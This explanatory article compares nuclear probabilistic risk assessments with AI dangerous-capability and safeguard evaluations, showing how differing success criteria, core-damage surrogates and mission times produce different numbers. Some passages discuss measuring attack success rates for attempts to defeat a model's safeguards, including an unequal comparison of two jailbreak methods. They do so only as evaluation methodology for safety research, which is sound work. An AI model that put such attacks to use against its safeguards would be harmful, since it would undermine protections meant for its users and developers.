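# Why risk evaluations of the same system disagree when they define success differently, and how to reconcile them

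## What a risk evaluation counts, and why two can differ

A risk evaluation is an organised attempt to find out how a system could cause harm and how likely that harm is. Engineers have evaluated nuclear power plants this way since the 1970s. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups now do something similar with AI models, looking for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. A regulator or a company that has to act on the results may have two evaluations of the same system, both by competent people, with quite different numbers. Sometimes one team made a mistake, but two teams can also differ because they counted different things, and in that case neither number needs correcting.

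Under the usual definition of risk, two evaluations can count different outcomes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes risk as the combined answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Evaluators must decide what "wrong" covers before they can estimate its likelihood, so the NRC lists choosing an outcome to prevent as the first step of an assessment. For power plants, that outcome is usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core.

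### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of how a system can fail that analysts use to estimate how often to expect bad outcomes. Some countries call it probabilistic safety assessment. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive PRA for nuclear power plants.

The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) explains the parts of a risk evaluation with a parachute jump. Leaving the aeroplane is the *initiating event*, the disturbance that starts the sequence. An *event tree* is a branching diagram of what can happen next. Here it has three branches: the main chute works and the jumper floats down; the main chute fails, the reserve works and the jumper floats down; or both fail and the jumper is a casualty. The condition at the end of each branch is its *end state*. Under each branching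 point is a *fault tree*, a diagram in which the analyst traces one failure back to its causes. The reserve chute may have tangled, or it may never have deployed, perhaps because the rip cord broke or the automatic release failed, and so on down to causes such as a dead battery.

Suppose a club makes 200 jumps a year, the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and the reserve fails once in every 100 times it is needed. Multiplying along the worst branch gives 200 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.002 casualties a year, or one in 500 years on average. The club's equipment officer instead counts every jump on which the main chute fails, including those that end in a safe landing under the reserve. The officer therefore gets 0.2 failures a year from the same tree and data, a hundred times the casualty figure.

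A reactor PRA has the same structure with many more branches. *Basics of Nuclear Power Plant Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2011), a set of course slides from the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives example frequencies of initiating events for one common reactor type. They range from 1.2 per year of operation for a general transient (a disturbance that calls for a shutdown but loses little coolant) to 5 in a million for a large break in a cooling pipe, with loss of grid power at 0.046. A simplified event tree in the slides branches on whether the reactor shuts down, whether short-term cooling works, and whether long-term cooling works. If all three go well, the end state is "OK". If only the long-term cooling fails, the end state is late core damage; if the short-term cooling fails, it is early core damage. A reactor that does not shut down has its own category.

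Analysts estimate the frequency of every sequence that ends in core damage and add the results, as the NRC's introductory web page *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains. The total is the *core damage frequency* (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year, though analysts have defined the start of core damage in more than one way. A Level 1 PRA stops there. A Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 PRA to injuries and contaminated land. So "the risk of this plant" can refer to at least three different numbers, even when analysts have no disagreement about the plant.

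A frequency of this kind is an average. Siu and colleagues point out that a plant whose frequency of losing grid power is 0.05 a year will not lose it exactly every 20 years. A PRA also does not predict which accident will come next.

### Dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. Even so, most dangerous-capability evaluations have the same components, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable list of them.

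A risk evaluation gives a system a *task*, such as breaking into a small practice network and copying a protected file. The *system* under test is a particular version of a model with particular settings, tools (it may or may not be able to run programs) and a budget, such as a cap on how much text it can produce. Because a model may act differently when given the same task twice, evaluators commonly run several *attempts*. A *judge*, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each attempt met the success criterion. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), automatic grading, often by a language model, is increasingly central to how organisations measure AI capabilities. Evaluators combine the judgements into a *score*, typically the share of attempts or tasks that succeeded.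 Someone then compares the score with a *threshold* to decide whether the model is dangerous.

Safeguard evaluations have much the same parts. The testers try to make a model comply with harmful requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to defeat the safeguards succeeds, according to the judge.

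### Success and acceptance

"Success" has opposite meanings in the two fields. In a PRA, it means that equipment and operators did their job and prevented harm. The NRC's glossary defines success criteria as the minimum combination of systems and components needed to carry out the safety functions, for instance one working water pump out of two. In a capability evaluation, success means that the model did the dangerous task, so a 99.9% success rate at breaking into networks would be very bad, while the same rate for a backup pump would be good.

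The reversal matters most when people argue about strictness, because asking for a stricter success criterion is a demand for caution in a PRA but can lead to reassurance in a capability evaluation. If a reviewer persuades a PRA team that the plant needs both pumps and not just one, more sequences end in damage and the plant looks more dangerous. An AI team might likewise be persuaded that the model must copy the file without setting off an alarm, but then fewer attempts count as successes and the model looks safer.

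A success criterion also differs from an *acceptance criterion*, which is the level of risk or capability that a decision-maker will tolerate. The NRC's safety goals are acceptance criteria. One of them caps the added risk of prompt death for people near a plant at 0.1% of the prompt-death risks that Americans generally face, and other countries set their limits differently. In AI, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That wording doesn't include a test score, so somebody still has to choose the tasks, the success criterion and the score that would show a model has crossed the threshold. Two teams can agree that a model succeeds 12% of the time but disagree about whether that is tolerable, or they can report different success rates despite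 having the same tolerance.

### What the number is an estimate of

Most of the numbers in this field have the same underlying form:

p(c, t) = P(outcome meets criterion c, given test conditions t)

Statisticians call the quantity p(c, t) the *estimand*, the exact thing that an evaluation sets out to measure. The figure that a team obtains is an *estimate* of it. In a capability evaluation the estimate is usually a plain fraction, successes over attempts. Nobody can run a reactor to destruction a thousand times, so PRA analysts assemble their estimate from parts, taking the frequency of each initiating event and multiplying it by a modelled probability:

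CDF = sum over initiating events i of [frequency of i × P(core damage, given i and the plant as modelled)]

The criterion c is in there too, in the words "core damage".

In an invented example, a team runs one model 100 times on the practice network and records everything. In 40 runs, the model gains control of a first machine, which is an intermediate step. In 12 of those 40, it also reaches the final goal of copying the protected file. Three analysts read these recordings and correctly report different success rates: 40% for gaining control of a first machine, 12% for copying the file, and 30% (12 of 40) for copying the file once the model controls a first machine.

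More runs would make each rate more precise but would not settle which of the two rates to care about. With 100 runs, the usual 95% margins run from 31% to 50% for the 40% figure and from 7% to 20% for the 12% figure. If the team made 10,000 runs and the rates held, each figure would be accurate to within about a percentage point, and the 28-point gap would remain.

The same thing happens with real test results, though it is harder to see. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Accuracy can mean how well the model does on exactly those questions, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions they might have come from. The wider estimate is more uncertain because it also has to allow for chance in which questions were included. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differ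 significantly in the narrow sense but not in the wide one. The word "accuracy" alone could mean either, and NIST finds that evaluators often don't make clear which they mean. *Position* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores measure, argues more broadly that different theories of what a "capability" is lead to systematically different readings of identical results.

### Three sources of a gap

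If a reported number is its estimand plus some error e, the difference between two teams' numbers is

[p(c₁, t₁) + e₁] − [p(c₂, t₂) + e₂]

and there are only three places for a difference to get in: the conditions t, the criterion c and the errors e. For this purpose it helps to let t stand for the system as examined (its version, settings and tools), and to let c stand for the whole rule of counting, including which tasks enter the rate and how many attempts each one gets.

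If t differs, the teams did not examine quite the same system. A power plant changes over the years as its owner replaces equipment and rewrites procedures, so a PRA that nobody updates gradually stops matching the plant. With AI models, such differences may be hard to see from outside. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. A developer's own team and an outside team may therefore report on the same model after testing it under very unequal conditions. Strictly speaking, a change in t also changes the estimand, but it deserves separate treatment because it has a much simpler remedy, which is to test the same version in the same set-up.

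Differences in c are disagreements about criteria, so repeating the test will not remove them. Most of what follows is about these differences.

The remaining reason two evaluations can differ is error, which includes bad luck in a small sample, a wrong failure rate for a valve, a judge's misreading of a transcript, and a fault in the test environment. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives examples of environment faults: an agent (a model that acts on its own through software) may be able to do a task but fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or hits a limit on how many requests it can send. Whether such a run is an error depends on the estimand, so no one can tell whether a team's number is wrong if the team never states its estimand. The failed run is correct data if the evaluators claimed to measure how often the agent finishes in that environment, but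 a mismeasurement if they claimed to measure the agent's underlying ability.

Real gaps between evaluations usually have more than one cause. In the practice network example, suppose one team reports 40% and another reports 6%. The first team counted footholds, while the second counted copied files. The second team also tested an older version of the model, which copied the file in 8 of 100 runs, and its checking program missed two of those eight. Starting from 40%, changing the criterion lowers the figure to 12%, switching to the older version lowers it to 8%, and the checker's errors lower it to 6%. The criterion therefore accounts for 28 of the 34 percentage points between the teams, the version for 4 and the checker's errors for 2. But this split depends on the order of the steps. If the older version gained a foothold in only 30 of 100 runs, changing the version before the criterion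 would attribute 10 points to the version and 22 to the criterion. There may be no single correct figure for how much of a gap comes from the criterion.

### When two results can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. Researchers routinely use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack method works better than others. The first condition, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the estimands can sensibly be compared, so that a difference between them would be evidence for the claim. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that the reported numbers measure those estimands.

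They explain coherence with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The two percentages are comparable, though there may be other questions about side effects or cost. Now suppose the researchers had measured survival at two years for the new treatment and at three years for the standard one. A reader would reject that comparison even if the sample were huge and the difference statistically beyond doubt. The comparison would also favor the new treatment, because survival can only fall over time and its patients were followed for one year less.

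In one published comparison of two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, one method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. No competent medical team would make such an unequal comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that the practice is common in AI testing.

Validity can fail even when the estimands match perfectly. In the medical analogy, both arms of the trial might report three-year survival while the clinic running one arm loses touch with its sickest patients. In AI evaluations, validity can fail because the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, or simply because the test items are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request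 does not obviously break the developer's rules. The earlier study had also reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one; seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge scores every answer accurately.

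An evaluation can also measure a precise quantity well and yield nothing useful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises the same concern about a well-known chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The chart shows the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an even chance of success. Readers tend to take it as a measure of AI's ability to develop software. Whether it is one depends on how closely the time a task takes a human tracks its difficulty for an AI, and running the tests more carefully cannot make the two correspond.

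Nuclear analysts met the coherence problem long before Chouldechova and colleagues wrote their conditions for AI. The NRC's glossary gives the example of "internal events", a standard label for accidents that start with equipment failures or human errors. Some analysts also include fires and floods inside the plant, some do not, and some do not specify. Two core damage frequencies "for internal events" may therefore estimate different things. The glossary is meant to help readers tell such communication problems from real technical disputes.

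Validity is harder to check for nuclear risk evaluations than for AI ones. An AI team with good records can rescore its 100 runs, but core damage accidents are too rare to test a plant's estimated core damage frequency against the number that occur. As Siu and colleagues describe it, the NRC's confidence in a probabilistic risk assessment therefore has to come from data on how often components fail, reviews of the model, and inspections and operating experience that have exposed mistakes in earlier models.

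## Where damage is said to begin

A reactor core that loses its cooling fails in stages, so a core damage frequency depends on where the analyst says damage begins. The water around the fuel boils away, and the exposed fuel heats up. Its cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel pellets, reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen and more heat. Radioactive gases escape from the fuel, the reaction with steam speeds up, and eventually parts of the core collapse. To calculate a frequency, the analyst chooses a point in this process and counts the accidents that go past it.

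The NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (2011) states that no universal quantitative definition of core damage exists. The 2009 edition of the PRA standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society defines it in words. Under that definition, the core must be uncovered and heat up to the point where "prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage are anticipated", and the damage must involve enough of the core to affect public health off the site if the material escaped.

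Two engineers could accept this definition and still disagree about whether a particular accident meets it, because "prolonged", "severe" and "enough" have no numerical thresholds. Checking the part about public health directly would take a full Level 3 PRA. Analysts doing a Level 1 PRA instead use a *surrogate*, a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard to define or observe. A typical surrogate for core damage is a water level or a temperature that a computer simulation can calculate.

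A surrogate is also practical because a plant's PRA covers tens of thousands of combinations of failures, far too many to simulate in detail. Analysts simulate some representative accidents, use the surrogate to sort each into damage or success, and build the results into the model's logic. Moving the surrogate's cut-off a little can therefore reclassify a whole group of accident sequences.

### Thirteen cut-offs for the same accidents

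Engineers had argued about surrogates for core damage for years before the NRC set out to measure how much the choice mattered. Coyne and Siu (2009), in *Investigation of Improved Characterization of Level 1 PRA End-States*, cited these debates as one origin of such a project. The NRC published the results in its *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment End-State* (2014). Its analysts simulated accidents at three US plants, Byron, Surry and Peach Bottom, using MELCOR, the NRC's computer code for severe accidents. They recorded when each simulation crossed each of thirteen surrogates. Because all thirteen were applied to the same simulations, differences between them cannot come from the plant, the code or chance.

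One of the Byron accidents begins when an electrical supply, DC bus 111, fails. Valves close and cut off the main water supply to the steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. The analysts assumed that the backup supply fails too. After 20 minutes the operators start to "bleed and feed", opening a relief valve to let hot coolant out while a pump injects cold water. This works until the steam generators boil dry. The reactor pressure then rises too high for the pump to overcome, injection stops for more than an hour, and the water drops below the top of the fuel.

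The table gives the time in hours at which three versions of this accident crossed each surrogate. In the base case, the reactor shuts down automatically after 40 seconds. In case A.1.2, the operators anticipate the problem and shut it down after 11 seconds. Case A.1.9 has 20% less decay heat, the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown.

| Surrogate for core damage | Base case | A.1.2: earlier shutdown | A.1.9: less decay heat |
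|---|---|---|---|
| Water below top of fuel | 1.35 | 2.52 | 2.12 |
| Water below two-thirds of fuel height | 1.47 | 2.82 | 2.38 |
| Water below one-third of fuel height | 1.58 | 3.03 | 2.63 |
| Hottest cladding above 922 K (1,200 °F) | 1.66 | 3.03 | 2.65 |
| Coolant leaving core above 922 K | 1.68 | 3.06 | never |
| First noble gases released from fuel | 1.81 | never | never |
| Over 3% of caesium released from fuel | 1.81 | never | never |
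| Hydrogen above 1% of the possible total | 1.88 | never | never |
| Hottest cladding above 1,478 K (2,200 °F) | 1.91 | never | never |
| Hottest cladding above 1,644 K | 1.92 | never | never |
| Hottest cladding above 1,853 K | 1.93 | never | never |
| Hottest cladding above 1,922 K | 1.94 | never | never |
| Oxide deeper than 17% of cladding thickness | 1.94 | never | never |

In the base case, the surrogates fall within 35 minutes of one another, between 1.35 and 1.94 hours. Analysts using different surrogates would disagree about when the damage began but would all count the accident as core damage.

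In case A.1.2, the criteria give different results. The water falls below one-third of the fuel height, and both the cladding and the coolant leaving the core pass 922 K. But the cladding peaks at 1,123 K and cools again, and the simulation shows no release of gas from the fuel. An analyst using a cut-off of 922 K would record core damage, while one using 1,478 K would record a success. In case A.1.9, even the two 922 K criteria give different results, because the cladding gets that hot but the coolant leaving the core does not.

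The NRC ran nine versions of this accident. All nine count as core damage under any of the three water-level criteria or the 922 K cladding criterion. Eight count under the coolant temperature criterion, and seven count under each of the remaining eight surrogates.

The first 29 seconds can matter a great deal two hours later because Byron produces about 3,587 megawatts of heat at full power. Over 29 seconds, that adds up to about 104,000 megajoules, which by the NRC's figures is about a third of the energy needed to boil all the water out of the steam generators.

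A low cut-off may compensate for a computer code's errors rather than reflect caution. The NRC describes cladding at 922 K as a common choice for codes known to underestimate how fast an exposed core heats up. An analyst with such a code might use 922 K, and an analyst with a better code 1,478 K, so that both reach the same conclusion about the same real accident. Comparing two cut-offs without knowing which codes they were used with can therefore be misleading. Sometimes the tool also limits the choice, since a simple spreadsheet that tracks the water level doesn't calculate cladding temperature.

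### How an earlier cut-off shortens the time to act

Even when an accident would pass every surrogate, the choice can change the core damage frequency, because it determines how long the operators have to prevent the damage. In another Byron simulation, the plant loses all AC power and its backup supply of water to the steam generators. The water reaches the top of the fuel after 117 minutes, and the cladding reaches 1,478 K after about 155. The NRC found that restarting emergency injection seven minutes before that second point was early enough to keep the cladding below 1,478 K. So an analyst who uses the top of the fuel gives the crew 117 minutes, and one who uses 1,478 K gives them about 148. (A real crew would also need time to realign equipment, which the calculation leaves out.)

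Suppose a crew has an even chance of restoring injection in any given hour. The chance that the crew has still not restored it is about 26% after 117 minutes and 18% after 148. The same blackout, with the same plant and crew, would then contribute over 40% more to the core damage frequency under the water-level surrogate.

### Why the NRC chose 2,200 °F

For its own plant models, the NRC settled in 2011 on a peak cladding temperature of 2,200 °F, which is 1,204 °C or 1,478 K. To compare the candidates, its analysts needed a benchmark for real damage. They took the point, at about 1,580 to 1,600 °C, where the reaction between zirconium in the cladding and steam becomes more energetic and heavy oxidation more likely. They then simulated blackouts and pipe breaks at Surry and Peach Bottom and measured how long before this point each surrogate came. They gave five reasons for choosing 2,200 °F:

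- The cladding always reaches it before the rapid oxidation starts.
- It is not overly conservative, meaning that it does not come far too early.
- It applies equally well to pressurized-water and boiling-water reactors, the two types in the study.
- The interval between it and rapid oxidation is fairly similar from one accident to another.
- It agrees with the limit in the federal regulation on emergency cooling systems.

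The later simulations cover a different set of accidents, so they can be used to check the reasons about timing. For the NRC's four base cases, the table shows how much earlier two of the surrogates came than 1,853 K, the lower end of the benchmark range.

| Accident | From top of fuel to 1,853 K | From 1,478 K to 1,853 K |
|---|---|---|
| Byron, loss of DC bus 111 | 35 minutes | 1 minute |
| Byron, leak during shutdown | 158 minutes | 3 minutes |
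| Peach Bottom, loss of AC power | 89 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Surry, steam generator tube rupture | 208 minutes | 14 minutes |

In all four cases, the cladding reached the 1,478 K surrogate shortly before rapid oxidation began, while the warning time from the water level varied by almost three hours. Water level is also a poor substitute for temperature because it differed widely between cases when the cladding reached 1,478 K. About 75% of the core was above water in the Byron shutdown case, while at Surry the water had fallen below the bottom of the fuel.

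These results support 2,200 °F as a sign that rapid oxidation is near, but they don't show that core damage, as the standard defines it, begins there. The NRC acknowledges that the benchmark is itself a surrogate. The temperature is also that of the hottest spot in the core, whereas the standard defines core damage as involving enough of the core to affect people outside the plant. Agreement with the regulation is more a convenience than evidence. The regulation includes a safety margin because large pipe breaks are hard to calculate, while the PRA analysts wanted a margin partly so that they could use a single criterion for every kind of accident.

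The case for a single temperature is weaker for a reactor that is already shut down. In four of the fourteen Byron shutdown simulations, the water fell below two-thirds of the fuel height, but emergency injection kept it above one-third and the fuel never overheated. In another simulation, a slow leak put more than seven hours between the first and last surrogates. The NRC therefore suggested a combination of water level, cladding temperature and caesium release for shutdown. It kept 2,200 °F for accidents at power and used it again in a 2016 report on Byron.

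### The clock as a second cut-off

An analyst also has to choose a *mission time*, the period over which equipment must keep working for the sequence to count as a success. The NRC's 2011 calculations generally used 24 hours. In most of them, the plant had either reached a stable condition or suffered core damage by then, so the limit made little difference.

It would make a large difference to the Surry accident. One of the thin tubes in a steam generator breaks, and reactor coolant leaks out through it. Pumps replace the lost coolant from a storage tank, but the NRC's analysts assumed that nobody refills the tank and that the plant cannot collect and reuse the water. The tank is empty within 12 hours. The steam generators keep removing heat for a time, using water from a second tank that nobody refills either. Water no longer fully covers the core after 34.7 hours, and the cladding reaches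 1,478 K after 37.9 hours.

An analyst who required only that the core be undamaged at 24 hours would count this accident as a success. At that point the fuel is still under water and nothing has melted, but the plant is on course for core damage 14 hours later. When five tubes break instead of one, the damage comes at about 23 hours, so the analyst would count that accident as a failure even though both lead to core damage. Of the 21 versions of the accident that the NRC listed, 20 end in core damage, and in 11 of those 20 the cladding reaches 1,478 K only after the first 24 hours. The 21 versions are not equally likely, and a few include operator actions that contradict the plant's procedures, so 11 in 20 is not a probability.

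The temperature and time cut-offs can also interact. In the slowest of the Byron shutdown leaks, the cladding passes 1,478 K at 23.92 hours and 1,922 K at 24.03 hours. With a 24-hour limit, the accident counts as core damage if the threshold is 1,478 K but as a success if it is 1,922 K.

Requiring a "safe and stable" end state deals with this by making success depend on the plant's condition as well as the time. A sequence counts as a success only if it ends with the plant in a state it can hold, which rules out a plant that is using up its last tank of water. At Surry, the analyst could not stop at hour 24 and would have to follow the accident further or include an action that stops the decline, such as refilling a tank.

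That does not mean the sequence must count in full as core damage. A day and a half is a long time to find more water. Suppose the crew would fail to find it once in 100 such accidents. An analysis that stops at 24 hours then counts none of the sequence's frequency as core damage, one that gives the crew no credit counts all of it, and one that models the refill counts 1%. The last figure is the most informative, but it depends on an estimate of human reliability over many hours.

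The NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* for the Duane Arnold plant (2020), which has the same main title as the 2011 report, examines whether a stricter end state would turn some apparent successes in the agency's own models into core damage. It describes those models as using a "notional 24-hour determination." The simulations gave some reason to think a stricter end state would matter, because high-pressure injection may not last in the long term if the plant's condensate storage tank, a large reserve of water, is unavailable. The NRC therefore recommended that its models check whether the tank is available whenever a sequence relies on that injection to keep the core covered.

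### Load and capacity

With a fixed cut-off, a peak of 1,477 K is a success and a peak of 1,479 K is core damage, though no engineer believes that anything decisive happens to a core in between. An alternative is to treat the cut-off as uncertain too. Call the highest temperature that the cladding reaches the *load*, L, and the temperature at which damage begins the *capacity*, C. Then

P(failure) = P(L > C)

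With n simulations whose peak temperatures are L₁ to Lₙ, the estimate is an average over the runs:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × sum over runs j of P(C < Lⱼ)

The NRC applied this idea in 2014 to an accident in which Byron loses every supply of water to its steam generators. The NRC's study copied the design of an earlier EPRI study so that it could compare MELCOR with MAAP, the code the US industry uses most. Both studies gave the capacity a triangular distribution, which rises from zero at 1,255 K to its highest point at 1,478 K and falls back to zero at 1,700 K. With that distribution, a run that peaked at 1,400 K would have about a 21% chance of counting as core damage, and one that peaked at 1,550 K about a 77% chance.

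The analysts ran 100 simulations with one relief valve available and 100 with two. They varied conditions between runs, such as the reactor's initial power, the time of shutdown, the flow through the pump and valves, and how quickly the operators began to inject water. They also drew a capacity for each run and counted the runs in which the load exceeded it. The table gives that count out of 100, along with the counts for three fixed cut-offs.

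| Temperature taken as core damage | MELCOR, one valve | MAAP, one valve | MELCOR, two valves | MAAP, two valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the distribution | 57 | 61 | 15 | 22 |
| 1,255 K | 57 | 63 | 15 | 26 |
| 1,478 K | 57 | 61 | 15 | 22 |
| 1,700 K | 57 | 60 | 15 | 19 |

In the MELCOR results, any cut-off between 1,255 and 1,700 K gives the same answer, because no run peaked in that range. Most of the simulated cores either stayed below about 600 K or ran away to 2,800 K, where the code stops treating the material as cladding. A few runs peaked between about 600 and 1,255 K, so a 922 K cut-off would raise the MELCOR counts from 57 to 58 with one valve and from 15 to 20 with two.

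The NRC called the agreement between the codes good for one valve and reasonable for two. The gap of seven runs with two valves could be due to chance, if one treats the runs as simple random samples of 100. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the codes, because EPRI had modelled a generic plant with a different steam generator design and a different water level for automatic shutdown.

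Mismatched definitions can hide a difference between two evaluations as well as create one. If one team reported MELCOR's 20 runs above 922 K and the other reported MAAP's 22 above 1,478 K, most of that gap would disappear and the codes would appear to agree almost perfectly. But MAAP has 26 runs above 1,255 K, so it must have at least 26 above 922 K.

### What a margin adds

Reporting only whether each run succeeded leaves out the load, in this case the peak temperature. In the MELCOR runs with two valves, 85 of the 100 count as successes. Eighty of those peaked at 890 K or less, most near 590 K, while the other five reached between 954 and 1,042 K. If the analyst reports the peaks as well, a reader with a different cut-off can sort the runs again without repeating any simulation.

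The *margin*, the distance between the load and the cut-off, also helps a reader judge how large an error would change the verdict. The NRC's 2011 report describes simulations of 15 breaks in Surry's cooling pipes, each at least six inches across. MELCOR's results are less certain for large breaks than for slower accidents. But the hottest of the successful cases peaked at 812 °C, about 400 °C below the cut-off, so the NRC concluded that it could tolerate more uncertainty for large breaks.

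The chance that the true peak cladding temperature was above the 1,204 °C cut-off depends on the size of the likely error in the calculated peak of 812 °C. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard error of 100 °C, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. With a standard error of 300 °C, it would be about one in ten. The margin also depends on the cut-off. Under the surrogate that uses 922 K (649 °C), the same case would have no margin and would count as core damage.

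Even a large temperature margin can be fragile, because temperatures in an overheating core escalate so quickly. When Byron's operators shut the reactor down after 11 seconds, the cladding peaked 355 K below the 1,478 K cut-off. With the automatic shutdown at 40 seconds, the core was destroyed, so a delay of less than 29 seconds was enough to use up the margin.

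## What is credited as enough to prevent damage

Once analysts have chosen a temperature that counts as core damage, they can use simulations to find what keeps the core below it. The simulations give a success criterion in the NRC glossary's sense (the minimum equipment needed) and the latest time at which operators can act. For example, the plant might require one pump and one valve, both in use within 40 minutes.

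For its 2011 report, the NRC simulated a blackout at Surry in which the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps leak heavily. The cladding reached the damage temperature after 2.14 hours. Restarting injection at that moment was too late to stop the fuel from melting, but restarting it half an hour earlier was soon enough, so the deadline lies between 1.64 and 2.14 hours. An analyst with only these two runs would probably set it at 1.64 hours, and might then count some crews as failing who would have saved the core.

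Equipment criteria enter a PRA through its fault trees. Suppose a plant has two relief valves. If cooling the core requires both, the analyst draws the tree so that cooling fails if either valve fails. If one is enough, cooling fails only if both valves fail. Two teams can therefore use the same failure data for the same valves and get very different probabilities of losing cooling if their criteria differ.

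### Two models of the same plant

In the US, a plant's owner and the NRC each keep their own PRA of the plant. The NRC's is a *standardized plant analysis risk* (SPAR) model, which follows a common pattern for all plants. NRC staff use it to judge how serious an inspection finding is, or how close an equipment failure came to causing core damage.

The two models usually agree fairly well. According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), for internal events, about 80% of SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of 2 of the owners' figures. Most of the differences arose because the owners used data from their own plants and the NRC used industry averages. But in some cases a few modelling assumptions accounted for a large gap. Under the plan, model developers should therefore note any significant difference in success criteria and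 calculate the effect of the major ones.

The NRC took most of the success criteria in its SPAR models from the owners' PRAs, so the two are not fully independent on this point. Some owners had used best-estimate calculations, which aim to predict what would really happen. Others had used design-basis calculations, which make pessimistic assumptions to show that a plant is safe with room to spare. A design-basis calculation may show that two valves are enough without testing whether one would be. If an analyst copies that result into a PRA as a success criterion, the PRA will require two valves even if one would be enough.

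As a result, plants that should behave alike in an accident had different success criteria. Better calculations would not remove every such difference. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018), in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*, point out that analysts also define scenarios differently, and that computer results vary with the modelling and with the person running the code. Together, these differences can lead to different equipment requirements for nearly the same design.

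### One relief valve or two

If a pressurized-water reactor's steam generators lose both their main and backup water supplies, the operators have to cool the core by *feed and bleed* (Byron's procedures call it "bleed and feed"). They let hot coolant out through relief valves on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure.

The NRC's model of Surry required two relief valves and one high-pressure pump for feed-and-bleed cooling to work. The owner's probabilistic risk assessment required only one valve. The dispute is over whether one valve can release enough steam to keep the reactor's pressure low enough for the pump to inject water.

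Suppose that each valve fails to open once in 100 times, so q = 0.01, and that the failures are independent. Then

P(failure if both are needed) = 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.0199

P(failure if either is enough) = q² = 0.0001

The choice of criterion changes the answer about 200-fold. But valves of the same make, maintained by the same people, sometimes fail for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of failures are of this kind. Each valve then has a probability of r = 0.009 of failing by itself, and there is a probability of c = 0.001 that both fail together:

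P(failure if both are needed) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)² ≈ 0.0189

P(failure if either is enough) = c + (1 − c)r² ≈ 0.0011

The gap has shrunk to about 17-fold. It shrinks much more if the operators might not start feed and bleed in time. In the last row of the table, the chance that they fail to do so is 2%.

| Assumptions | Both valves needed | Either valve enough | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 199 |
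| A tenth of failures common to both valves | 0.0189 | 0.0011 | 17 |
| As above, plus a 2% chance that the crew fails | 0.0385 | 0.0211 | 1.8 |

So two PRAs can differ sharply about the valves and still produce similar totals, but their results diverge when someone uses them to judge an inspection finding. Suppose one valve is found to have been broken for a year. If cooling needs both valves, feed and bleed could not have worked that year, and the probability that it fails rises from 0.0385 to 1. If either valve is enough, that probability rises from about 0.021 to about 0.030. The first increase is roughly a hundred times the second, so the same broken valve could look like a grave problem in one model and a modest one in the other.

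### Testing one valve at Surry

The dispute was worth settling because accidents in which Surry lost all feedwater and feed and bleed then failed contributed about 9% of the core damage frequency from internal events in the NRC's model. Other accident sequences also relied on feed and bleed.

For the 2011 report, the NRC ran three simulations with MELCOR in which Surry had one relief valve and one high-pressure pump. The simulated operators did nothing except turn off the containment sprays. The pump started only when rising pressure in the containment building triggered it, and the valve opened and closed automatically. One simulation used 13.9% more power than Surry produces, to represent the most powerful plants of the same general type. The table gives times in hours from the loss of feedwater.

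| Event | Normal power, immediate shutdown | Normal power, shutdown after 29 seconds | Higher power, shutdown after 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generators dry | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Signal to start injection | 1.96 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| Water first below top of fuel | 10.90 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
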